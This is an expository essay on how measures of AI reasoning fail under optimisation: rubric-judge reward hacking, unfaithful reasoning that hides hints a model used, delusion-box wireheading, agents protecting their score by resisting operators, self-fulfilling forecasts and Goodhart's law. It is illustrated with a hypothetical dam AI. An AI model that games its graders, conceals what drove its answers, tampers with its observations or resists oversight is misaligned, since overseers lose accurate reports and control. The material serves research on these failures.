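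Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted such biases in a judge to study how gaming begins. They added a bonus of 0.5 to the ordinary score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. Exploitation generally started sooner when good answers already tended to have the feature, probably because training on good answers also strengthened the feature. Training with an ordinary judge raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the judge that rewarded self-praise led to gaming that lowered the score from 42.8 to 36.1.

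Biases that nobody planted have similar effects. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared training judges with a panel of three leading models from different developers. On scientific answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 76% of criteria, and it mostly erred by giving credit that the panel refused. A stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92%.

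The researchers then looked at the criteria that the judge had newly marked as satisfied during a model's training. In medicine, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, all three panel members rejected 39% of these at first, and that share rose to 65% as training went on. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes. They sometimes accepted an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion, and they gave credit for claims that an answer only hinted at, or for being on the right topic without making the required point.

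A better judge can't make up for a missing criterion. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with the stronger judge, panel members who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but judges without a rubric preferred its earlier answers. The new answers covered more, but they were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most of the criteria rewarded an answer for including something, so training on them encourages a model to include everything.

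In medicine and science, the panel members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other. So by 2026, the best AI judges could apply a rubric to ordinary answers about as reliably as a person. This doesn't show that they are as reliable on answers from a model trained for hundreds of steps to get high scores from them.

One way to detect the difference is to grade answers with a second judge throughout training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a judge that is too generous by a constant amount raises all its scores equally, so constant bias can't explain a case where the training judge's scores rise while a stronger judge's fall. To reduce gaming, the paper leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the model can't tailor its answers to one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair a rubric's defects before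 training starts. The two methods could work together, since dropping criteria at random can't add a missing one.

### Checking the checker

DeepSeek returned to grading reasoning in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) because many mathematical problems ask for a proof and have no final number to check. Models trained on final answers often accepted invalid proofs. The researchers therefore trained a *verifier* to list a proof's faults and score it 0, 0.5 or 1, rewarding it for matching human experts' scores.

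A verifier could still earn this reward if it correctly gave a bad proof zero but invented the faults it listed. The researchers therefore added a second verifier, which checked whether the faults were real and whether they justified the score. With this check in the reward, the average quality of the first verifier's criticisms, as measured by the second verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the first verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before.

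They then trained a model to write proofs and assess them honestly. Leaving out a requirement about format, its reward was

$$R=0.76\,s+0.24\,\bigl(1-|s'-s|\bigr)\,m ,$$

where $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the model gave itself, and $m$ is the quality of its self-criticism. A worthless proof that the model calls perfect earns nothing. If the model accurately describes what is wrong with it, the same proof earns 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1, so the model does best by finding and fixing its own mistakes before it finishes.

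With a long search, the final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Human experts graded these proofs, so the scores don't depend on the verifier's own judgments. The results show that AI graders can be good enough to use in training, at least for competition proofs.

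The method can still miss mistakes because, in the search, a single model both wrote the proofs and checked each one up to 64 times. Repeated checks catch mistakes that the model detects some of the time, but not those it never detects. In the last two rounds of training, automatic checks also replaced the experts who labelled new proofs, although Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement.

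### Proofs that a machine can check

A proof assistant such as Lean removes the need for judgement about the steps. The author writes the proof in a formal language, and a program checks that each line follows from the axioms and earlier lines by fixed rules. If any step is wrong, the whole proof fails, and a confident tone or padding doesn't change the result.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies a similar idea outside formal proof. A process reward model predicts whether a step is right, so a model in training can exploit the reward model's errors. The paper instead uses a program to check each step against a declaration of the kinds of input and output it may have. At the dam, such a check could confirm that a step calculating a volume multiplies a flow by a length of time. The check is exact, but it covers only the kinds of input and output, so it would still accept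 the flow from the wrong day.

Even a complete formal proof establishes only the statement that someone chose to prove. Consider two statements about the dam:

- For every storm, there is a gate schedule that keeps the town dry.
- There is a gate schedule that keeps the town dry in every storm.

The first can be true when the second is false, because each storm may need a different schedule. The authority needs a controller that keeps the town dry using only the information available as the storm develops, and neither statement quite expresses that. Lean would accept a correct proof of any of these statements, but this wouldn't show whether it was the right one to prove. The proof might also assume that no more than 500 cubic metres of water a second enters the reservoir, which only measurements of the river can support.

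Counting theorems wouldn't help, for the same reason that counting truths doesn't: an AI could collect points for trivial sums indefinitely.

### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

Step scorers and AI judges grade the text of a model's reasoning. That text is *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer, but a model may reach an answer one way and describe another. For Lightman and colleagues, one advantage of step grading is that it rewards models for following reasoning that people endorse. But if the written steps didn't produce the answer, step grading rewards the model only for writing them.

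In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested faithfulness by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and checking whether models that used a hint mentioned it. Biddulph and Carroll adapted this test in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026). In half of their questions, they included a hint towards a wrong answer, such as an answer field in the question's data, and rewarded models for giving that answer. Models learned through reinforcement learning to follow the hints, but often didn't mention them in their written reasoning.

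Another of their tasks shows how a judge can discourage honest self-criticism. The model had to link two words through a chain in which each neighbouring pair appears in a common phrase, then list possible objections to each link. An AI judge read the whole response and decided which links were valid, so the model could lose points by admitting that a link was doubtful. With enough training, it could score better by declaring every link sound, although the instructions asked for criticism.

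Biddulph and Carroll chose tricks simple enough for a model to carry out without writing anything down. Written reasoning is probably more revealing when a task is too hard to do without it. But penalising reasoning that looks bad can change the text without changing the behaviour.

In another experiment, a second model tried to raise the first model's reward by repeatedly rewriting its instructions, without changing its internal settings. When the rewritten instructions led to frequent cheating, they usually described the trick in plain language. Deleting those lines reduced the cheating and improved performance on the real task. What a model learns this way is easier to inspect than what reinforcement learning builds into its internal settings, though the written reasoning may still leave things out.

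### Grading the use of evidence

When a model searches for information, a grader can compare its reasoning with what it found. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* introduced SeekBench, a benchmark for this. Experts labelled more than 1,800 steps from 190 searches. They marked whether the evidence was clear, whether it was enough to answer the question, and whether it supported each step of the reasoning.

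Suppose the dam AI is looking for the date of the valley's worst flood and finds a page that mentions "the great flood" without a year. The page doesn't answer the question, so the AI should search again. In tests on small models from 2025, agents with insufficient evidence found enough fastest by rewording the query or following up a lead, while repeating the same search barely helped. Agents trained by reinforcement learning answered without having found good evidence in 35% of searches, compared with 63% for the untrained model. But they more often failed to answer when they did have good evidence, in 8.5% of searches compared with 3%.

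Evidence supported few of the reasoning steps. The best average was 27%, from an untrained model that had been shown some examples. All the agents scored worst on steps that planned the next search. Those low scores may be partly unfair, because a plan to look in the parish records contains few claims that evidence could support.

Grading the process also revealed abilities that were not visible in the final answers. When the researchers gave the untrained model evidence that other agents had collected, it improved on those agents' answers by more than any trained agent did. The trained agents' advantage seems to have come largely from better searching.

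These larger comparisons covered more than 28,000 searches, far too many for experts to read, so GPT-4.1-mini labelled them. It agreed fairly well with the experts on the original sample. But the agents had not been trained to get good labels from it, and a developer who used its labels as a reward could teach them to write steps that only look supported.

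## Chosen evidence: scoring well by changing what is observed

An agent that searches before it answers also chooses its evidence. Most of the measures described so far take the evidence as given, but a system that can act may be able to improve its score by changing what it observes, or even what happens. Suppose the water authority mounts a motorised camera beside the dam, lets the AI aim it, and scores the AI every minute on how well it predicted the next picture. The AI gets the best score by aiming the camera at a blank concrete wall instead of the churning water of the spillway.

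### The dark room

The AI's choice is a version of the *dark-room problem* from neuroscience. According to Karl Friston's *free-energy principle*, living things act to minimise surprise, meaning the log loss of their model of the world on what they sense. Free energy is an upper bound on this surprise. Critics ask why, if the principle is right, animals don't find a dark, silent room and stay there.

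*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents the debate as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, replies that surprise depends on the model as well as on the sensations. A dark room minimises $H(s)$, the unpredictability of the sensations $s$ alone, but an organism minimises $H(s\mid m)$, its average surprise given its model $m$. Suppose an animal's model gives a 1% chance to an hour of darkness and 9.9% to each of ten ordinary daytime scenes. Its surprise is then 4.6 nats for an hour in the dark room and 2.3 nats for an hour outside, so it leaves. Friston takes animals that live in caves to be ones whose models give darkness a high probability.

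The information theorist Thornton objects that almost any behaviour minimises surprise under some model. He imagines several robots filming a football match when a pink blob appears in the picture. One expects pictures to consist of blobs, so it does nothing. Another expects fine texture everywhere, so it wanders the stadium until it finds a tartan flag to look at. A robot that understands football recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. Friston answers that evolution selects the model with the lowest average surprise in its environment. The philosopher Clark asks what determines which environment and period to average over.

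Sun and Firestone pressed the objection further in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020). Hunger doesn't explain why anyone would leave the room, because steadily growing hunger is easy to predict. An expectation of being elsewhere might, but the agent could remove the mismatch either by leaving or by coming to expect the dark, which may take less effort. Friston's reply therefore needs expectations that evidence can't change, but people do revise these. Someone who always drinks when thirsty will stop after learning that the water is unsafe, or after joining a hunger strike. Sun and Firestone also doubt that such expectations explain much. If people dance because they predict that they won't stay still, a suitable prediction could explain any behaviour.

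Defenders of the theory gave two replies. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark treat goals as predictions held with great confidence, so an agent that confidently expects to be well fed has to go and eat. In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argue that an agent minimising its error over the long term will explore, because what it learns improves its later predictions.

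Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, answer both. They add a thermostat and a nutrient drip to the dark room, so that it satisfies every bodily expectation, and point out that people still wouldn't stay. If the optimistic predictions also cover friends and hikes, they are desires under another name, since what counts as optimistic depends on what someone wants. Pessimistic predictions are a further problem, because a person who expects to drink too much tonight may take less cash to the bar, even though drinking too much would make the prediction correct. Seth and colleagues also don't say how long the long term is, and a terminally ill patient who takes one last trip has little future prediction left to improve.

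Sun and Firestone have the stronger argument about training an AI, whatever the dispute means for brains. Friston's reply requires a model that keeps expecting daylight, but training changes a predictor's expectations to fit what it observes. After a few hours of viewing concrete, the dam AI will expect concrete, and its loss will be close to zero.

An engineer could prevent this by fixing one expectation so that training can't alter it, such as a 99% chance that the river is below four metres. The AI would then always receive a penalty of 4.6 for a high reading and 0.01 for a low one, so an AI that controlled the gates would keep the river low. But the 99% would then be a utility function written as a probability, not a forecast, and nobody could prove it wrong by measuring the river.

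### The noisy television

Rewarding an agent for being surprised gets it out of the dark room. Researchers do this when a task gives so little reward that an agent acting at random would rarely find any. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Yuri Burda and colleagues, 2018) trained agents in 54 environments, mostly video games, with no reward except their own error in predicting what they would observe next. Many of the agents still played surprisingly well. One reason is that losing sends the player back to the start of the game, which the agent has seen many times and can predict.

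Burda and colleagues then put a television in a maze and let the agent change the channel, which brought up a random picture. The agent could not learn to predict random pictures, so changing the channel kept producing prediction error and therefore reward. Agents learned to reach the maze's goal much more slowly with the television on, although some got there after longer training. At the dam, an AI rewarded for surprise would aim its camera at the spray from the spillway, where no two pictures match, and leave it there.

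The fault is easy to measure with a screen of static. If the screen has 1,000 pixels, each black or white at random, every picture has a probability of $2^{-1000}$ and a surprise of 1,000 bits, however long the agent watches. *Novelty or Surprise?* uses static to contrast this kind of surprise with *Bayesian surprise*, which measures how far an observation changes the observer's beliefs. Once a viewer has worked out that the pixels are random, another screenful is just as improbable but doesn't change the viewer's beliefs.

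The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has proposed remedies along these lines since 1991. His central idea is to reward an agent for getting better at predicting, not for how large or small its error is. In a later version the reward is *compression progress*. Let $h$ be everything the agent has observed so far, and let $C(p,h)$ be the number of bits that a compression program $p$ needs to store it. When learning turns the program $p_{\text{old}}$ into $p_{\text{new}}$, the agent's reward is

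$$r = C(p_{\text{old}},h)-C(p_{\text{new}},h).$$

Suppose the dam AI can watch any of three things, and needs the following number of bits to store each picture:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Static | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| River | 800 | 500 | 500 |

An AI that minimises surprise chooses the wall, and one that maximises it chooses the static. An AI rewarded for compression progress gets no reward from either. In the second week, when it discovers how the water moves, it gets a reward of 300 bits for each stored picture of the river. It then has a reason to look for something new.

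Compression progress is a much better objective than either of the other two, but it depends on what the agent can learn. If the river contains a further pattern that this AI can't find, the AI can't distinguish that river from one with no pattern left. The reward also doesn't depend on whether a pattern matters. If a screen displayed a new breakable code every morning, the AI would keep getting rewards for cracking the codes but would learn nothing about floods.

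### A box that rewrites observations

The wall and the static are at least real things in view of the camera. An agent with enough control over its surroundings could also tamper with the camera. In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, modelled this with an imaginary device called the *delusion box*, which sits between the world and the agent's senses. At each step $t$ the world produces an observation $o^e_t$, and the agent receives

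$$o_t=d_t(o^e_t),$$

where $d_t$ is a program that the agent has chosen. At first the program passes everything through unchanged. But the agent can replace it with one that always outputs a picture of a calm river.

Ring and Orseau asked which agents would use the box. Their agents resemble the theoretical agent AIXI but differ in what they maximise.

The *reinforcement-learning* agent maximises a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of its observations, so it programs the box to show a reward of 1. It doesn't need to be sure that the box exists. If it expects an average reward of $\bar r$ without the box, it will use the box at the latest when its probability that the box exists passes $1/(2-\bar r)$, which is two thirds when $\bar r = 0.5$. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) later gave a similar account of reward alone, in which a "self-delusion function"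 turns the real reward into the one the agent observes.

The *goal-seeking* agent gets a single reward when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and the reward halves with each step it takes. Suppose the goal is a full reservoir. Filling the reservoir takes ten steps, but the box can display a full one after a single step. The agent will use the box once it assigns a probability greater than 1 in 512 that the box exists.

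The *prediction-seeking* agent gets a point for each observation it predicts correctly. It would make many mistakes while learning to predict the real world, but far fewer while learning that there is a box. It can then program the box to output a constant, creating the equivalent of a dark room, and predict every observation correctly from then on.

The *knowledge-seeking* agent tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can. If $\rho(h)$ is the probability it initially assigned to the whole history $h$ of its actions and observations, its utility is $-\rho(h)$, so it looks for observations it would not have predicted. Suppose eight models of the river are equally likely at first, and each day of watching the real river rules out half of those that remain, leaving one after three days. If the agent instead spends those days using the box to watch the output of its own program, it sees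 the same pictures whichever model is true, and all eight remain. It may learn from trying the box that the box exists and how it works, but after that the box only blocks its view of the river.

Ring and Orseau call these results "arguments" and don't claim full proofs, as *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) also points out. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* notes that the last argument relies on the box being unable to produce random observations. If the box could toss fair coins, the knowledge-seeker would find its output as unpredictable as anything in the world, which would create the noisy-television problem.

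*Model-based Utility Functions* proposes a remedy intended for more kinds of agent. The agent would first infer a model of its environment, then calculate utility from that model, not directly from its observations. An AI that valued a low river would then gain nothing by showing itself pictures of one. This works only if the part of the model that the designers call "the river" actually represents the river.

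An agent absorbed in its delusion box can still be dangerous. Ring and Orseau considered what happens when the environment can alter or delete the agent's program. In a simplified case, the best reinforcement-learning agent acts exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because it can give itself the full reward as long as its program is intact. They suggest that a goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box. Similarly, if the dam AI's score adds up over many years, it would have a reason to stop anyone from turning the camera away from the wall, because that would lower its score.

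### What a knowledge-seeker would do

Of Ring and Orseau's four agents, only the knowledge-seeker behaves as its designers intended, which makes it a natural candidate for an AI that aims to think better. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) describes it as an agent that needs no teacher or rewards and aims to explore its world completely and optimally. Orseau proved that, for some ways of weighting the future, it eventually acts as well as an agent that knew its environment from the start, a guarantee that AIXI lacks.

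In 2013 Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter extended the design to worlds that contain real randomness. Their agent maximises *information gain*, which is Bayesian surprise measured over possible worlds. If $w(\nu)$ is the agent's probability for world $\nu$ and $w(\nu\mid e)$ is its probability after observing $e$, the expected gain is

$$\sum_e P(e)\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid e)\,\log_2\frac{w(\nu\mid e)}{w(\nu)} .$$

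Suppose the dam AI gives a 50% chance that a landslide has blocked a tributary. A clear view of the tributary would settle the question and provide one bit of information. A view through fog that gives the right answer 90% of the time would provide 0.53 bits. A screen of static would provide none, because its patterns don't depend on whether the tributary is blocked. The three researchers proved that their agent doesn't treat noise as information, and that it learns to predict even the consequences of actions it doesn't take.

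This deals with both the dark room and the television, but the agent might cause harm in order to learn. The quickest way to find out how fast a flood travels down the valley is to open the spillway and watch, and the formula doesn't count the damage to the town. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter proved that the agent avoids traps from which it can't escape, because a trapped agent stops learning. But this protects only the agent's ability to keep learning, and the agent could learn a lot from flooding a town.

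Thorough exploration can also destroy the agent doing it. In *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Hutter studied reward-seeking agents that are guaranteed to end up acting optimally in every computable environment. Such an agent can't leave any possibility permanently untested, because however bad an action looks, there is some computable world in which repeating it for long enough leads to great rewards, and the agent might be in that world. They proved that, under an assumption that roughly rules out near-perfect rewards in the real environment, the agent is certain to be destroyed or incapacitated eventually. For example, if each dangerous experiment has a 1% chance of doing irreversible damage, the chance of escaping damage through 300 of them is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%, and it falls towards zero as the experiments continue.

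The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that may leave some questions open. Cohen and colleagues describe one that explores by handing control to a human mentor, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. They guarantee only that it will eventually do about as well as the mentor. For a dam above a town, that seems a good trade, but the agent then depends on the mentor's judgement of which experiments are acceptable, when a pure desire for knowledge was supposed to be enough.

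### Forecasts that make themselves true

An AI that can neither aim a camera nor open a gate may still change what it is scored on, because people read its forecasts. Suppose the authority asks the dam AI each June for the chance that the town will run short of water by August, and publishes the answer. Residents who read a high number fill tanks and bathtubs, which makes a shortage more likely. If the AI announces a probability $p$, let the real chance of a shortage be

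$$f(p)=0.1+0.8p .$$

A forecast is accurate only if $p=0.1+0.8p$, which gives $p=0.5$. But the AI's expected Brier loss is

$$f(p)(1-p)^2+(1-f(p))\,p^2=0.1+0.6\,p(1-p).$$

This is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ and 0.10 at $p=0$ or $p=1$. The only accurate forecast gets the worst expected score of any forecast.

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty when the forecast doesn't affect the event, but it can fail to when the forecast does. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) explains this failure by splitting the Brier loss into the forecast's error, $(p-f(p))^2$, and the unpredictability of the outcome, $f(p)(1-f(p))$. Ordinarily a forecaster can reduce only the error, but the dam AI can also reduce the unpredictability by changing what happens in the summer. If it announces 0, its error is ten percentage points,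 which adds 0.01 to the loss, but the unpredictability falls from 0.25 to 0.09.

Announcing 1 gets the same score as announcing 0, so the score gives the AI no reason to prefer a summer with water to one without. If announcing $p$ made the real chance of a shortage $0.12+0.8p$, the expected penalty would be 0.12 for announcing 0 and 0.08 for announcing 1. The AI would then do best by declaring a shortage certain, which would raise the chance of one to 92%.

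In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in general, and their simulations cover the first shortage example. They call a forecast a *fixed point* if it is still accurate once it has been announced. They proved that, for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases where exactly one forecast is accurate but some other forecast scores better. If the function $f$ is drawn at random from a reasonably smooth distribution, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero.

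Changing the scoring rule helps only a little. Under the log score, announcing 0 would risk an infinite loss, so the AI does best by announcing about 4% or about 96%. The real chances are then about 13% and 87%, so either forecast is still off by about nine percentage points. Even a weak influence on the outcome distorts forecasts. If the chance is $0.24+0.2p$, where $p$ is the announced forecast, the accurate forecast is 30%, but announcing 23% gives the best expected Brier score, although the real chance is then 29%. Oesterheld and colleagues found that substantial errors were common in their simulations with five possible outcomes.

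For yes-or-no events, they showed that a specially designed scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as desired, provided there is a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect events. But such a rule penalizes errors very unevenly. A small error near 67% might receive a vastly larger penalty than the same error near 50%, so a system trained on the rule might never learn to forecast well near 50%. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to accurate.

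Several forecasts may be accurate at once. In another of the paper's examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide from the forecast whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if published. The expected Brier loss is 0.24 at 60% and 0.09 at the other two. So even an AI restricted to accurate forecasts has a reason to avoid 60%, but its score gives it no reason to prefer 10%, where the bank probably survives, to 90%, where it probably fails.

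Whether a system learns to exploit its influence depends on how developers train it. If they train it on stored records, the outcomes are already fixed, and each update moves the forecast towards what happened. Much the same happens if the authority retrains the AI every year on the latest results and treats them as fixed. If the AI first announces a 90% chance of a shortage, the real chance is 82%, so it announces 82% the next year, then 76%, then 70%, and approaches 50%, where the forecast is accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several procedures of this kind lead to accurate forecasts. An algorithm that gives the AI credit for the outcomes its announcements cause will instead push its forecasts towards 0% or 100%.

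Accuracy still doesn't guarantee a good result. With yearly retraining, the forecast in the bank example would drift to 10% if it started below 60% and to 90% if it started above. The bank's survival would then depend on which side of 60% the first forecast happened to fall on.

### Taking the influence out of the score

One remedy is to make the forecast conditional on how people respond. The AI would state the chance of a shortage if residents hoard water and the chance if they don't. If the forecast affects the shortage only through hoarding, neither chance depends on what the AI announces. Conditional forecasts also help when no single forecast could be right. Boeken and colleagues give the example of an epidemic in which the government imposes distancing if the forecast chance of an outbreak is above 50%, and this prevents the outbreak. If the forecast is lower, the government does nothing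 and the outbreak happens. Every such forecast is wrong, but "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct.

But conditional forecasts create a new incentive, because the authority observes only the option it takes. Suppose it will choose whichever of two planting schemes the AI rates as more likely to give a good harvest. The real chances are 50% for the first and 25% for the second. If the AI reports both honestly, the authority picks the first, and the AI's expected Brier loss is 0.25. If it reports 20% for the first and 25% for the second, the authority picks the second, and the expected loss falls to about 0.19. The AI's forecast for the second scheme is accurate, and nobody tests its false forecast for the first. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't rule out such problems in general.

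They offer two ways round this. The authority could pay the AI mainly according to how good the harvest is, and add a small bonus for accuracy that is never large enough to make a worse scheme pay. That requires a utility function for harvests, so the score no longer measures accuracy alone. The other way is to remove the outcome's unpredictability from the loss. If $n$ similar towns receive the same forecast $p$ and a share $\hat p$ of them run short, the loss is

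$$(\hat p-p)^2-\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n-1}.$$

On average this equals the squared error alone. In the shortage example, announcing 0 would now lose 0.01 on average and announcing 0.5 would lose nothing, so the accurate forecast would score better. But the authority would need at least two towns that respond to forecasts in the same way, and it has only one.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to the model and constructs a simple class of scoring rules that discourage manipulation. Competition between forecasters may also help. Rubi Hudson has proposed scoring several forecasters against each other, so that one's gain is another's loss. If an event becomes easier to predict, it becomes easier for all of them, so none gains an advantage from that alone.

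A more direct approach is to score only forecasts that nobody reads. In 2017 Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a *counterfactual oracle*, a question-answering AI whose answers a random device occasionally hides. People read the other answers, but only the hidden ones are scored, so the AI can't improve its score by influencing readers and does best by answering as if nobody will read what it says.

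The published forecasts then describe what would happen if nobody read them. Suppose the chance of a water shortage is 10% without a forecast, because few people would hoard water. The AI would report 10%, but once residents had read that, more of them would hoard and the chance would rise to 18%. For some purposes, a forecast that ignores its own effect is more useful. If the AI predicts that a flood would catch thirty people at the campsite, the authority can close the campsite and keep them safe, even though the forecast then turns out wrong.

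Scores also become scarce. If the device hides one daily forecast in a hundred, the authority gets three or four scores a year, and to get more, it must do without more forecasts. The authority would have to keep the hidden forecasts from everybody, including the engineers and any program that sets the gates. A hidden forecast might be a flood warning, and the authority could score it only by leaving the town unwarned.

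## Validity: testing whether a measure survives being optimised

Most of the measures described so far have a known loophole that lets an AI score well despite poor thinking. The water authority can close these loopholes, but an AI in training may find others. The authority therefore needs to test a measure before training the dam AI on it.

Psychologists have a similar problem with tests of intelligence and personality, and they distinguish reliability from construct validity. A test is *reliable* if repeating it gives nearly the same result, and it has *construct validity* if it measures what its designers want to measure. Suppose the authority writes 400 questions to find out whether the AI understands floods. The AI gets 91% of the odd-numbered questions right and 90% of the even-numbered ones, so the test looks reliable. But if most of the questions are about the meaning of words such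 as "spillway", the test measures vocabulary rather than understanding of floods.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) describe several kinds of evidence for construct validity in *Measuring what Matters*. A test's questions should cover every important part of the ability, and its scores should predict how well a system later does in real use. Scores should also correlate with those from other tests of the same ability, and not with those from tests of different abilities. They reviewed 445 language model benchmarks with 29 experts. Only 53% of the benchmark papers gave evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

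One of the review's examples is the mathematics contest AIME, which bans calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model can handle awkward numbers. The review's own assessments were not fully reliable. When two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A test can pass all these checks and still lose its validity once developers train systems to do well on it.

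### Selecting for error

*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The regressional form needs no trickery. Suppose the score $M$ of each version of the dam AI is its true quality $G$ plus an independent error $\xi$. The developers train 1,000 versions and keep the one with the highest score. That version is probably good, but it has probably also been lucky. If quality and error both follow bell curves centred on zero, the expected quality of a version with score $m$ is

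$$\mathbb E[G\mid M=m]=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\operatorname{Var}(G)+\operatorname{Var}(\xi)}\;m .$$

If quality and error have equal variance, half of the apparent gain from picking the highest-scoring version is real. With a standard deviation of 1 for each, the highest-scoring of 1,000 versions scores about 4.6 points above average but is only 2.3 points better. If the error has four times the variance of the quality, a fifth of the gain is real, so the highest-scoring version scores 7.2 points above average but is only 1.4 points better. The correlation between score and quality is 0.71 in the first case and 0.45 in the second, and its square is the share of the gain that is real.

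Selection still helps here, and the developers would be wrong only if they believed the winner's score. With equal variances, the best of ten versions is only 1.1 points better than average, so trying 1,000 is worthwhile.

The problem is worse when the error has a *heavy tail*, meaning that very large errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Suppose the score is exactly right for 999 versions in 1,000, and the other one finds a flaw in the scoring that adds at least 100 points. Flaws twice as large are half as common, and a version's quality doesn't affect its chance of finding one.

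| Versions tried | Chance that the winner exploits a flaw | Winner's average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | about 0 |

Trying more versions helps up to a hundred or so. Beyond that, the top-scoring version is increasingly likely to be the one that benefits from the biggest flaw in the measure, and such a version is no better than average.

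*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of optimising a score depends on how its errors are distributed. Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.99 with quality. If the errors follow a bell curve, the score remains a useful guide until selection reaches roughly the top one in 50 billion. If the errors have a heavy enough tail, selecting more strictly than the top 14% can be counterproductive. In the worst case, the largest errors occur among the worst options, and expected quality falls without limit as selection becomes stricter. A dam AI that tampers with its gauge might be such an option, since tampering could raise its score enormously while leaving the town without a warning.

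*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that a common safeguard, penalising a model for moving away from its original behaviour, doesn't solve the problem when errors have heavy tails. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises the opposite case, in which quality has a heavier tail than the error. An extreme score then usually reflects extreme quality, so strong selection remains useful. But developers seldom know the shape of either tail before they start optimising.

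### When the proxy stops tracking quality

In the extremal form, a proxy works in the range where people have observed it and fails outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. The step scorer that gave full reward to a one-sentence solution failed similarly, because a lack of detectable mistakes is a good sign only in an ordinary solution.

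The causal form arises when someone acts on the proxy directly. Suppose the versions of the dam AI that write longer explanations also forecast better, because working through more of the problem causes both. If the authority starts rewarding length, it will get padding instead of better forecasts, because length was correlated with accuracy but didn't cause it.

In the adversarial form, somebody else has a reason to break the connection between the measure and the goal. A company that wants to sell a forecaster to the authority might train it on the storms the authority uses as a test. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the supposed case of colonial officials in India who offered a reward for dead cobras, and people then bred cobras to collect it.

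These forms need different checks. New questions expose luck and memorised answers, because neither carries over, but they don't expose a flaw in the measure itself. A judge that gives extra marks for self-praise will give them on new questions too, so the authority needs a second measure that doesn't share the flaw. If a seller could train on the second measure, the authority has to keep it secret.

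### Is gaming inevitable?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that gaming is a permanent result of limited evaluation, so developers can't simply repair it. Their model comes from economic work on employees who neglect the parts of a job that their employer can't measure. A task has $N$ qualities, of which the evaluation covers only $K$. The agent divides a fixed amount of effort among them, with diminishing returns on each. If the developers value quality $i$ at $w_i$ and the evaluation rewards it at $r_i$, the agent acts as if its weight were

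$$\tilde w_i=\begin{cases}\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers it,}\\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it doesn't,}\end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, as opposed to the developers' real aims. Qualities outside the evaluation always lose weight relative to the others, so the agent puts too little effort into them.

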